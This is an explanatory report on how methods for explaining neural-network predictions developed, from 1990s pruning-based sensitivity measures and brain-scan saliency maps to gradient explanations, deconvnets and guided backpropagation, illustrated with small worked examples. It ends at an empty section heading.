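# How methods for explaining predictors developed, from 1990s sensitivity analysis to decomposition

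## What is there to explain about a prediction?

Explaining a prediction means identifying which parts of an input led a trained model to its output. The need arises most often with neural networks, which learn from examples and give no reasons for their outputs. A network may classify a photograph as "boat" without showing whether it relied on the hull, the water or some text in the corner of the picture. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) link explanation to checking models, because high accuracy can come from an artefact in the data, and anyone who wants to use a model in medicine or in a self-driving car has to know that it relies on the right features.

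The methods work on a model that already exists. Montavon and colleagues call this post-hoc interpretability, as opposed to designing a model to be readable from the start. For each prediction, most of the methods return one number per input feature. Researchers call this number an attribution, a contribution or a relevance score, and this report usually uses "relevance score". When the input is an image, the scores form a second image called a heatmap, which commonly shows pixels that raised the output in red and pixels that lowered it in blue.

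### Layers, weights and a forward pass

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x, a list of numbers x1, x2 and so on, and returns a score. For a photograph, the numbers are pixel values. A classifier usually has one output per class, which is the score for that class. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write these scores as S1(x), S2(x) and so on, and explain one at a time, usually the one for the correct class. Below, f(x) stands for whichever class score one wants to explain.

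The simplest predictor is the linear model, f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2 + …, where the numbers wi are weights set by training. A linear model can separate two classes only with a straight boundary. A neural network gets past this limit with hidden layers, which are rows of simple units between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the logistic function, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1, as a common choice at the time. The networks in most of the later work use ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative sum into zero. A unit is called on if its output is positive and off if it is zero.

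One small network will serve as the example throughout. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 − 2x2)

f = h1 + 2h2

The forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer. For the input x = (3, 1), the first hidden unit gives h1 = max(0, 3 + 1) = 4 and the second gives h2 = max(0, 3 − 2) = 1, so the output is f = 4 + 2 × 1 = 6. The network has no biases, so an input of (0, 0) gets a score of 0. The whole 6 therefore has to come from the two inputs, and the question is how much comes from the 3 and how much from the 1.

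Even in a network that fits on three lines, one cannot tell from the weights alone how x2 will affect the score. The input x2 pushes h1 up and h2 down, but whether the push on h2 changes the score depends on x1. With x1 = 3, raising x2 from 1 to 2 switches h2 off, and the score falls from 6 to 5. With x1 = 1, h2 is already off, and the same change raises the score from 2 to 3. Craven describes this as a general obstacle in networks with hidden units, where one usually cannot determine the effect of a feature in isolation because the values of other features mediate it.

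### The gradient and the backward pass

The derivative of a curve at a point is its slope there. A function of several inputs has one slope per input, the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi, which measures how fast f changes when xi moves a little and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes. In a linear model, the slope for xi is wi at every point. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its slopes stay constant as long as no unit switches on or off, and they can jump when one does.

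The slopes of a network come from the chain rule, which Ancona and colleagues describe in terms of paths. The slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all paths from that input to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along it. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so a path through a unit that is off contributes nothing. For example, the network 2 × max(0, 3x − 1) has a single hidden unit. At x = 1 the unit is on, the output is 4 and the slope is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. At x = 0 the unit is off, and the slope is 0.

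Large networks have far too many paths to list. The backward pass avoids listing them by starting at the output and working back through the layers, combining at each unit the slopes it has already found for the layer above. This is the backpropagation algorithm, known mainly as a way of training networks. In training, the pass starts from an error, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels, and finds the slope of that error with respect to each *weight*, so that a small change to the weights can reduce it. To explain a prediction, one can instead start from the class score and continue the pass down to the *inputs*. The two uses are easy to confuse because they share an algorithm, and some early methods, such as the saliency map of 1995, did score inputs by their effect on the error.

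The backward pass is also fast. One forward and one backward pass give the slopes for all the inputs, however many there are. The obvious alternative is to alter each feature in turn and rerun the network each time, which Ancona and colleagues report can take hours for a single image. This difference in speed partly explains why so much of the later work sends a quantity backward through the network, even when that quantity is no longer a slope.

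### One prediction, or the model as a whole

"What has this network learned about boats?" and "why did this photograph get a high score for boat?" are different questions, and an answer to one may be of little use for the other. Montavon and colleagues define an *interpretation* as the translation of an abstract concept, such as a class the network has learned, into something a person can look at or read. They define an *explanation* as the collection of input features that contributed to the decision for one given example. An interpretation of "boat" might be an artificial picture that the network scores very highly, while an explanation of one photograph's score is a heatmap over that photograph. If the network responds to sails and to hulls, and the photograph shows a rowing boat, the artificial picture may be full of sails, which did not contribute to the photograph's score.

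Usage of "local" and "global" varies outside this group. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call an account of a single prediction local and an account of a model's average behaviour over a dataset global. Ancona and colleagues apply both words to single predictions. Their *local* attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and their *global* attribution describes a feature's effect measured from a baseline, a reference input such as all zeros. This second distinction is between slopes and contributions, and it is easiest to see in a linear model.

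### Slope and contribution in a linear model

Ancona and colleagues give an example in which two investments, x1 and x2, determine a person's capital in ten years: C = 1.05x1 + 10x2. The slopes are 1.05 and 10. If the person puts 20,000 into the first investment and 500 into the second, the capital comes to 26,000. Each feature then has both a slope and a contribution to the total, which is 21,000 for x1 and 5,000 for x2.

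| | Amount invested | Slope wi | Squared slope wi² | Contribution wixi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First investment, x1 | 20,000 | 1.05 | 1.1025 | 21,000 |
| Second investment, x2 | 500 | 10 | 100 | 5,000 |

The slopes show where a little more money would earn the most, and the second investment's slope is much larger. But the first investment accounts for about four fifths of the 26,000, as the contributions show. Both rankings are correct, and they do harm only if a reader confuses them, which is easy to do with a heatmap because it shows the scores as colours without units.

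Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) put the distinction in general form in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. Sensitivity analysis scores an input by how strongly the output reacts to a change in it. In a linear model, this gives each feature the score wi², or |wi| in another variant. The score does not depend on the feature's actual value, so two people with entirely different portfolios would get the same explanation. It also loses the sign of the weight, so a feature that counts against the class looks just like one that counts for it. Decomposition splits the value of the prediction itself, and for a linear model it can use the terms of the sum, giving each feature the score wixi. A feature then scores highly only if the model reacts to it and it is present in the input, so a pixel with the value zero scores zero however large its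 weight.

The scores wixi also add up to f(x). Samek and colleagues call this property conservation and define a decomposition by it. Montavon and colleagues point out that squared slopes instead add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point. In their example of a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis shows which changes would raise or lower the network's score for "car", but it leaves open the more basic question of why the network sees a car in the picture at all.

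Samek and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis with decomposition on a picture of a scooter, using a network's score for the class "scooter". Sensitivity analysis gave high scores to stretches of empty street. They suggest that painting a motorbike-like shape there would have raised the network's score, so the output was sensitive to those pixels even though nothing there was evidence of a scooter. The decomposition marked the scooter-like structures that were actually in the image. Samek and some of his co-authors had developed the decomposition method they were testing, and a single picture is weak evidence. But one should expect the effect on the street whoever runs the test, because sensitivity analysis measures the slope of the network's score with respect to each pixel.

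A weakness of contributions is that they depend on what zero means. Suppose a linear model contains the term 0.5 × temperature. At 20 degrees Celsius, the temperature contributes 10. If the model is rewritten in kelvins, with a smaller bias to offset the shift, the slope and every prediction stay the same, but the temperature's contribution rises to about 147. In a model with a bias, the contributions add up to f(x) minus the bias, which is the difference between the input's score and the score of an all-zero input. A contribution therefore always involves a comparison with some reference, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Zero is the natural reference for money invested, but for the brightness of a pixel it means black, which does not obviously represent the absence of information.

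Conservation is also a weak requirement. In the example network, one could assign all 6 points to x1 and none to x2, and the sum would still be correct. Samek and colleagues note that a good decomposition must meet further criteria, including a sensible relation between a pixel's score and its effect on the function. In a linear model without a bias, few would dispute using the terms of the sum as the contributions. A network with hidden layers has no such terms, because there is no single weight wi by which to multiply xi, although its slopes are still well defined at almost every point and one backward pass computes them. Anyone who wants contributions from a network must first decide what a contribution is, and much of the later disagreement is about that decision.

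### From written rules to learned weights

Researchers were studying explanation well before neural networks were widely used. In the 1970s, physicians could type WHY or HOW into MYCIN, a Stanford program that gave advice on infections, and it would print in English the rules behind its current question or conclusion, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. By 1983, Swartout was objecting in *XPLAIN* that such programs could describe the rules they followed but could not justify them. Explaining predictors with learned weights was a different problem, because they had no such rules to print.

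According to Hansen and Rieger's *Interpretability in intelligent systems*, MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975, which its makers had acquired from medical experts. A typical neural network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, and no expert had stated any of them. Craven adds that a hidden unit often doesn't correspond to a concept a person would recognise, because a meaningful feature may be spread over many units and each unit may take part in many features. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik called it "all but impossible" to determine why a trained network makes a particular decision.

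Several researchers first responded by trying to extract rules from trained networks. Towell and Shavlik turned a network of 3,000 links, trained to recognise promoters in DNA, into a short set of rules that classified new examples at least as well as the network did. But they had built the network from rules, and their method did not extend to networks with an arbitrary starting point. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* removed that restriction by analysing the network as a whole. He tested his method on a network that modelled a robot arm, looking for rules that separate safe joint positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. After 10,000 rules he had covered 84.4% of the possible positions. The rules were accurate, but there were too many to help a reader understand the arm. Thrun doubted that compact rules exist for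 every network, and wrote that neural networks "are their own best description".

In most of the work described below, researchers abandoned rules and turned to sensitivity analysis and the input gradient, decomposition of the score among the inputs, explanation by perturbation or optimisation, and the study of what a model has learned in general.

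## What did the sensitivity methods of the 1990s measure?

Several sensitivity methods of the 1990s measured how much removing an input would raise a network's training error. The idea came from pruning, which means deleting weights from a trained network to make it faster and more accurate on new data. To prune a network, researchers had to work out which weights were unnecessary, and they soon asked the same question about inputs.

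### Deleting weights

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error caused by deleting it, that is, fixing it at zero. A small weight can matter a great deal when it multiplies a large value, as in the investment example, so the common shortcut of deleting the smallest weights first could remove important ones.

One could compute saliency directly by deleting each weight in turn and running the whole training set through the network again. Le Cun and his co-authors considered this too laborious and estimated the result with a Taylor expansion, which predicts how a function changes near a point from its slopes and curvatures there. If each weight ui changes by a small amount δui, the training error E changes by approximately

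δE ≈ Σ gi δui + ½ Σ hii δui² + ½ Σ hij δui δuj

where gi is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, hii is the curvature in the direction of that weight alone, and the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. The first sum is zero if training has reached a minimum of the error, because all the slopes are zero there. Le Cun and colleagues also dropped the last sum, which amounts to assuming that deleting two weights together does the same damage as deleting each one separately. Deleting weight k changes it by −uk, so its saliency is

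sk = ½ hkk uk²

A backward pass much like the ordinary one computes all the curvatures hkk for roughly the price of a gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 2,578 free parameters that read handwritten digits. Deleting parameters in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of size. The formula predicted the actual rise well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the parameters, and then began to fail, partly because the pairs it neglected mattered more. When they retrained the network after pruning, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss on the training or test data. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights, and proposed a method that uses all the second derivatives, including those for pairs.

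In another trial, Le Cun and colleagues removed a whole layer from an earlier network with 10,000 parameters. The training error rose tenfold, but the network misclassified fewer test digits. The error was the mean squared distance between the network's outputs and their targets, and outputs can be far from their targets while the correct digit still gets the highest score. So when any method scores parts of a network by their effect on the error, a high score doesn't necessarily mean that removing the part would make the network's decisions worse.

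### Removing inputs

Moody (1994), in *Prediction Risk and Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, applied the same reasoning to inputs. He defined an input's "sensitivity" as the average rise in squared error over the training examples from replacing that input with its average value. He chose the average rather than zero because training adjusts each hidden unit's bias to the usual level of its inputs, so a zero would disturb the network for reasons unrelated to the lost information. For a temperature in kelvins, for example, zero would be far outside the range of the training data.

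The name can mislead modern readers because this sensitivity concerns the error, not the output. It can be computed directly when there are few inputs. For larger problems, Moody gave a shortcut that multiplies the slope of the error with respect to the input by the distance from the input's value to its average. He noted that a minor extension of backpropagation computes these slopes, so this work already used a backward pass from the error to the inputs.

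Moody wanted smaller networks that predict better. In *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, he and Utans had used the measure on a network that predicted the credit ratings of 196 firms from ten financial ratios. The estimated error on new firms was lowest after they removed two of the ratios. In *Economic Forecasting* (Moody, 1995), the same kind of pruning cut a model of American industrial production from 48 inputs to 13. *Variable selection with neural networks* (Cibas, Soulié and colleagues, 1996) presents Optimal Cell Damage, a relative of Optimal Brain Damage that prunes whole input variables. It scores a variable by adding up the saliencies of the weights that lead out of it. All of these studies ranked the inputs to get a better predictor and did not need the ranking after pruning.

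### The saliency map of 1995

Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) treated the ranking as the result in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*. They worked with brain scans, and wrote that in medicine one typically wants to interpret a model to understand the process that generated the data. They defined the saliency of an input channel as the change in the cost function, here the squared training error, when that channel is removed. The saliencies form a map when drawn at the positions of the original pixels.

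Their data came from positron emission tomography (PET), which measures brain activity indirectly and produces a three-dimensional image made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. Each scan had tens of thousands of voxels, but they had only 64 scans to train on. A network with so many inputs and so few examples ordinarily has far more weights than the data can determine, which they call extremely ill-posed. They avoided this by using principal component analysis, which finds a small set of basis images that can be combined to rebuild every training scan. Sixty-four scans need at most 64 basis images, so the network can take 64 numbers per scan instead of tens of thousands without losing any information about the training data.

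The network therefore never receives a voxel directly, so to remove one, Mørch and colleagues set it to zero in every basis image. Because they had first subtracted the average scan from all the scans, this has the same effect as fixing the voxel at its average, as Moody's method does. But their definition also calls for retraining the network after the removal and comparing the new cost with the old. They considered using the error on new data instead, which is closer to what a scientist cares about, but judged that so few scans would give a poor estimate of it.

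Retraining a network once per voxel was infeasible. Mørch and colleagues instead expanded the cost function to second order, as in Optimal Brain Damage, but in both the change to the basis images when a voxel is removed and the change to the weights when the network is retrained. The first-order term in the weights vanishes because the slope of the cost function with respect to the weights is zero after training. They dropped every other term that contains the change in the weights, reasoning that neighbouring voxels in a scan are highly correlated, so a network loses very little when one voxel is removed and its best weights should move only by an amount of order 1/I, where I is the number of inputs. The remaining terms estimate how much the cost function changes when a voxel is removed *without* retraining.

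The last step, the Gauss-Newton approximation, simplifies the second derivative of a squared error. That derivative has one part made of products of the network's slopes, and another that multiplies the network's curvature by its remaining errors. Gauss-Newton keeps only the first, so one needs no second derivatives of the network at all. The outcome is easiest to read for a network that takes its inputs directly. Let ej be the target minus the output for training example j, let xij be the value of input i in that example, measured from its average, and let sij be the slope of the output with respect to it. Removing the input changes the output by about −sij xij. If the cost is half the sum of the squared errors, it changes by about

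δEi ≈ Σ ej sij xij + ½ Σ (sij xij)²

with both sums running over the training examples. The product sij xij is the slope times the value, the quantity that served as the contribution in a linear model. In the first term each product is weighted by the error the network still makes on that example, so the term can be negative and is zero for a network that fits its training data exactly. Mørch and colleagues did obtain negative saliencies from networks they had pruned, and counted them as zero.

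### Two maps of the brain

Mørch and colleagues tested the method on two PET data sets, each with 8 subjects scanned 8 times. In the first, the subjects made rapid eye movements at eight different rates, and the network was trained to predict the rate from the scan. Each image had 128 × 128 × 48 voxels, of which 34,863 remained after masking. The largest cluster of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. In the second data set, the subjects rested during four scans and did a finger-tapping task (finger opposition) during the other four, and the network was trained to tell the two states apart. The map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex, which is involved in controlling movement.

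Both results make anatomical sense, and the eye-movement map agreed with the results of two established statistical methods on the same scans. This is fair evidence that the map is not noise, but weaker evidence that it describes the network, because a method that ignored the network and marked the voxels most correlated with the task could have passed the same test.

They also checked the approximations on three slices of the brain by computing the change in cost from actually removing each voxel and comparing it with the estimates from the first-order term alone and from both terms. The maps of the actual change and the two estimates looked almost identical. They also reduced a single slice to nine different resolutions and found that the error of both estimates fell as the number of voxels grew. With several thousand voxels, the second-order term made hardly any difference. Going by the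 formula above, this is probably because each product sij xij gets smaller when the output is spread over more inputs, and its square shrinks even faster.

Mørch and colleagues write that the numerical example supports leaving out the retraining, but they also computed the "true" maps without retraining, as they explain in a footnote. The comparison therefore shows that the expansion is accurate for voxels removed from a fixed network, but it cannot show that retraining would have left the map unchanged. The only support for that claim is the argument from correlation.

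### A cost is not an output

The 1995 map describes a model over a whole data set, and computing it requires the correct answers. Later saliency maps usually describe the slope of the output for a single image and don't require correct answers. The example network shows what difference the correct answers make. For the input (3, 1), its output is 6. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output to 1, and setting x2 to zero raises it to 9.

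Suppose that the only training example is (3, 1), that its target is 6, and that removing an input means setting it to zero. Without retraining, removing x1 raises the cost from 0 to ½ × 5² = 12.5, and removing x2 raises it to ½ × 3² = 4.5. Both saliencies are positive, even though x1 pushed the output up and x2 held it down. Now suppose the target is 9. The network still computes 6 in exactly the same way, but removing x2 now brings the output to its target, so the cost falls from 4.5 to 0. The saliency of x2 has gone from 4.5 to −4.5 only because the target changed. This is useful for pruning, where an input that makes the predictions worse should be removed, but it is hard to defend as an account of how the network reached 6.

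A second example uses the linear model f = 2x1 + 0.5x2 and four training examples, the combinations of x1 = ±0.1 and x2 = ±1, with targets given by the same formula, so the model fits them exactly. Removing x1 causes an error of 0.2 on each example, which raises the loss (half the sum of squared errors) from zero to ½ × 4 × 0.04 = 0.08. Removing x2 causes an error of 0.5 on each example and raises the loss to 0.5. Removal therefore ranks x2 as more important, while the squared slopes, 4 for x1 and 0.25 for x2, rank x1 higher.

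| Input | Values in the data | Slope | Squared slope | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | ±0.1 | 2 | 4 | 0.08 |
| x2 | ±1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| x1 in units ten times smaller | ±1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The slope of x1 is large, but x1 hardly varies, so it contributes little to the model's predictions. The last row shows x1 after a change of units, such as from centimetres to millimetres. The predictions and the effect of removing x1 stay the same, but its squared slope falls by a factor of 100 and drops below that of x2. A researcher who ranks inputs by slope must therefore first put them on a common scale, and the ranking will depend on the scale chosen. Optimal Brain Damage also gives 0.08 and 0.5 in this linear model, because each input has a single weight, so deleting the weight removes the input.

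### With or without retraining

Retraining would not change the values in the table, because x1 and x2 vary independently and neither can replace the other. But if the training set contained only (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1), x2 would always be ten times x1. With the weights fixed, removing x1 then raises the error by 0.04, and removing x2 raises it by 0.25. With retraining, removing either input alone does not raise the error. If x1 is removed, for example, the weight of x2 can grow from 0.5 to 0.7, and the model again fits both examples exactly. Removing both inputs still raises the error by 0.49. Scores from retraining can thus rate every member of a highly correlated group, such as the voxels in a brain scan, as dispensable even when the group as a whole is not.

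Retraining is still the right procedure for choosing the next model's inputs, because the choice depends on whether the remaining inputs can take over from the one removed. In *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, Romero and Sopena (2008) compared scoring features with and without retraining. They found that temporarily removing each feature and retraining the network before scoring that feature significantly improved the selection. They add that people had hardly used this idea in practice, although it is intuitive. Mørch and colleagues themselves call retraining essential when examples far outnumber inputs, since removing a single input may then shift the best weights noticeably.

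To find out what an existing network relies on, one should keep its weights fixed, because retraining produces a different network that may solve the problem in another way. Mørch and colleagues dropped the retraining term for speed. This departed from their own definition, but arguably gave them a better explanation of the network they had trained.

### Measures that leave out the error

Other researchers of the period did rate inputs by how the output responded to them. Steppe and Bauer's *Feature Saliency Measures* surveys the methods then in use and divides them into two groups. Derivative-based measures rate a feature by how the network's output, or its probability of error, changes with that feature. Weight-based measures rate a feature by the size of its outgoing weights, without using the data. In the example network, x1 has outgoing weights 1 and 1, and x2 has 1 and −2, with squared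 lengths of 2 and 5. A weight-based measure would always rank x2 first, even for the many inputs at which h2 is off and the weight of −2 has no effect on the score.

A derivative-based measure avoids this by taking the slopes at actual data points. Averaging these slopes over a data set gives a ranking of the features for the model as a whole. Scientists came to use such rankings in their research. In medicine, Khan and colleagues (2001) trained networks to distinguish four types of childhood tumour from gene activity, and ranked the genes by how sensitive the classification was to each. In ecology, Gevrey and colleagues (2003) compared several methods for assessing what each variable contributes to a network, including one based on partial derivatives. These rankings described the model's behaviour over many samples, so a doctor with one patient would have needed the slopes for that patient,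 before averaging.

### How much would another map differ?

The saliency maps of 1995 have no error bars, although each is based on only eight people. Hansen, who co-wrote the paper, later returned to this problem with Rieger. They give two reasons why an explanation may not be unique. First, there are many ways to make a map and no agreement on which is correct. Second, the data are noisy and limited, so a new sample of subjects would produce a different model and therefore a different map.

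Neuroimaging researchers had tools for both problems well before the recent wave of work on explanation. For the first, they had compared nine interpretation schemes on brain data. It was hard to tell how far the schemes disagreed because their scores were on incompatible scales, so Hansen and others devised a way to standardise the maps. Researchers can then average the maps into a consensus map and measure how far each scheme departs from it. For the second problem, a framework called NPAIRS resamples the data, for instance by splitting it into halves, training a model on each half and comparing the two maps. Repeated splits give an estimate of how much each voxel's score varies. Dividing each score by its standard deviation then reduces high scores that depend on which subjects were in the sample.

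Neither tool detects a map that is wrong in the same way every time. Hansen and Rieger point to a case, first discussed in neuroimaging, in which correlated noise misleads someone interpreting even a linear model. Suppose that one voxel records a signal plus some noise, and another records only the same noise. The best predictor subtracts the second voxel from the first. Removing the second voxel raises the error because the noise is no longer cancelled, so that voxel gets a high saliency in every half of the data. The model does need the voxel, but a neuroscientist would be wrong to read the map as showing which brain regions are involved in the task.

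## How did the gradient become an explanation of a single prediction?

In 2010 Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, based mainly in Berlin, used the gradient at one point to explain the prediction for that point, instead of averaging slopes over a data set. They objected in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that feature selection and input pruning only show which inputs matter overall. Averages can also hide an effect. In one of their examples, a classifier separates *Iris versicolor* from two related species, one with smaller petals and one with larger. Larger petals bring a flower of the small-petalled species closer to *versicolor* but take a flower of the large-petalled species further away, so the slopes have opposite signs. An average over both species could be near zero, even though petal size matters most for each.

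### The explanation vector

For a two-class classifier, Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation vector of an input as the gradient of the positive class's predicted probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the corresponding feature would raise or lower the probability, and the size shows how strongly. The calculation doesn't use the input's correct label, so the method explains wrong predictions in the same way as right ones.

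Many classifiers don't output a probability that can be differentiated. A nearest-neighbour classifier returns only a label, which changes abruptly at the boundary between classes and is constant everywhere else. A support vector machine, a popular classifier at the time, computes a continuous score. But with a common choice of settings, that score tends to zero far from the training data, so its gradient points the wrong way beyond the outermost examples.

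For these classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth stand-in called a Parzen window classifier. It estimates the probability of class c at a point x from the labels that the original classifier gives to the training points xi:

p̂(c | x) = [Σ k(x − xi) over the points labelled c] / [Σ k(x − xi) over all points]

Here k is a bell-shaped curve of width σ, so the estimate is the share of nearby points labeled c, with closer points counting for more. They choose the σ that makes the stand-in disagree with the original classifier on the fewest test points, then take the gradient of p̂. In their test on handwritten twos and eights, the stand-in disagreed with a support vector machine on 2% of the test digits.

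However, agreement on labels doesn't guarantee agreement on slopes. Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure gives identical explanations for two classifiers with identical labels, even if they reached those labels in completely different ways. The stand-in therefore shows where the boundary between the classes runs, but not the computation behind it.

### A test on chemical compounds

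Their main experiment used a Gaussian process classifier, which needs no stand-in because it outputs a probability with a known gradient. They trained it to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA, a risk that drug developers have to rule out. They had laboratory results for 6,512 compounds and used 2,000 for training and 4,512 for testing. They described each compound by 142 counts, one for each type of molecular substructure.

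Chemists already knew that some substructures, called toxicophores, tend to make a compound mutagenic, and that others, called detoxicophores, counteract them. The classifier had no access to this knowledge, but nine of the ten toxicophores among its features had mostly positive slopes, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones. To test whether someone could have discovered the toxicophores this way, Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 features by average slope. The nine toxicophores came near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the detoxicophores near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The tenth toxicophore ranked 81st, probably because very few compounds in the data contained it.

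The older methods could have produced an averaged ranking like this, but not the result for steroids. Epoxide is a toxicophore, and its slope was just below zero in almost all the steroids that contained it, but positive in almost all the other compounds that did. Pharmacologists had described this immunity of steroids in 1983. A second toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, also seemed to have less effect in steroids, and Baehrens and colleagues had not seen this discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

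As with the brain maps of 1995, comparing an explanation with known science tests the classifier and the explanation together. If the classifier had learned a spurious pattern, a correct explanation would have contradicted the chemistry. The evidence is also about groups of compounds; nobody checked the explanation of an individual compound against an independent answer.

Baehrens and colleagues point out that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is at its maximum, for example in the middle of a cluster of similar examples. Second derivatives can then show which feature matters, though not in which direction. This fails where the probability is completely flat, but a Parzen window approximation of the classifier with a larger σ can still capture its coarse structure at points not too far from a boundary. Vanishing slopes, which came to be called saturation, motivated several later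 methods.

### The saliency map of 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same idea to a convolutional network that classified photographs into 1,000 categories. Such a network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records in a feature map how strongly each filter responds at each position. One backward pass gives the slopes for every pixel, so the method needs no stand-in.

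They started from a linear model, in which they took the size of each weight as the importance of its pixel. A network isn't linear, but near a given image I0 its class score S is approximately

S(I) ≈ w · I + b

where w is the gradient of S at I0. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some unit switches on or off. The example network equals 3x1 − 3x2 around the input (3, 1) and x1 + x2 around (1, 1), so each input has a linear model of its own, and the saliency map displays the weights of that model. Simonyan and his co-authors thus chose the slope of the linear model over its contributions.

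A colour image has three slopes per pixel, for red, green and blue. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" took the largest absolute value of the three for each pixel, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image. Like the squared slope, the absolute value discards the sign.

Baehrens and colleagues had differentiated a probability, but Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before the softmax, the final step that turns scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum. Their reason, which they gave for a related technique that generates images, was that one can raise the probability of a class just by lowering the scores of the others. With two classes, the slope of the probability P1 is

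∂P1/∂xi = P1(1 − P1)(∂S1/∂xi − ∂S2/∂xi)

With two classes, the gradient of the probability P1 mixes the slopes of both class scores, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. At P1 = 0.99, the difference between the slopes is multiplied by about 0.01. The gradient of the class score avoids both effects, but it also leaves out the competition between classes. When a network chooses between two similar breeds of dog, the features they share may dominate the map of either score without affecting the choice.

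Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object, and tested this in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, where a program has to name an object and draw a box around it. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background, used a segmentation algorithm to divide the image by colour, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, the error was 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9% but, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. Their entry from the previous year, which was also trained on locations, had an error of 50.0%.

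It is hard to judge the maps by these figures. For 17.7% of the validation images, the correct class was not among the network's five guesses, and those errors have nothing to do with localisation. The colour segmentation may also have raised the score by turning a few scattered marks into a good outline. A map that correctly showed a network reacting to the background, as in the scooter picture, would have lowered it.

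### Three ways back through a ReLU

At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit inside a network. They tried to run the network in reverse with what they called a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. They set every other unit in the layer to zero and passed the remaining activation back down the network, applying three operations at each layer.

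The first operation undoes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of a feature map. During the forward pass, the deconvnet records the position of each maximum in a "switch", and on the way back it returns the value to that position. It then sets negative values to zero, because the feature maps it reconstructs are never negative. Finally, it applies the network's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. Zeiler and Fergus used the resulting pictures to find faults in the first two layers of a leading network of the time. They made its first filters smaller and more closely spaced, and improved its accuracy.

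Simonyan and colleagues noticed that the deconvnet procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient. Both convolve the signal with flipped filters at a convolutional layer, and the deconvnet's switches route the signal through max-pooling as the gradient does. The two differ only at the ReLU, where the backward pass blocks the signal if the unit was off in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative.

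In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max-pooling. It therefore had no switches, and the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures from its higher layers. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, combines the two conditions by letting a signal through only if the unit was on *and* the signal is positive. They wanted to keep out the influence of units that decrease the activation under study. The pictures were much sharper than the deconvnet's, including in a network with max-pooling. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

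For the example network at (1, 1), the first hidden unit receives a sum of 2 and is on, while the second receives −1 and is off. Each method starts with a 1 at the output, so the signals that reach the hidden units are their outgoing weights, 1 and 2. The gradient passes only the first signal, because the second unit is off, and gives (1, 1) at the inputs. The deconvolution rule passes both signals, because both are positive, and gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 at the first input and 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 at the second. Guided backpropagation blocks the second signal, because that unit is off, and gives (1, 1), the same as the gradient.

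| Rule | Passes the signal if | f at (1, 1) | f at (3, 1) | h1 − 2h2 at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit is on | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (−1, 5) |
| Deconvolution | the signal is positive | (3, −3) | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | both conditions hold | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | (1, 1) |

The deconvolution rule gives this network (3, −3) for every input, because the calculation doesn't depend on x. In a network with max-pooling, the switches do depend on the image, which explains why the deconvnet worked so poorly without them.

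The last column uses a variant of the network in which the second unit lowers the output. Raising x1 from 3 to 4 now reduces the output from 2 to 1, and the gradient for x1 is correctly −1. The deconvolution rule and guided backpropagation both block the negative signal to the second unit, so they give x1 a positive score, which has the opposite sign to the slope.

### Why the altered rules redraw the image

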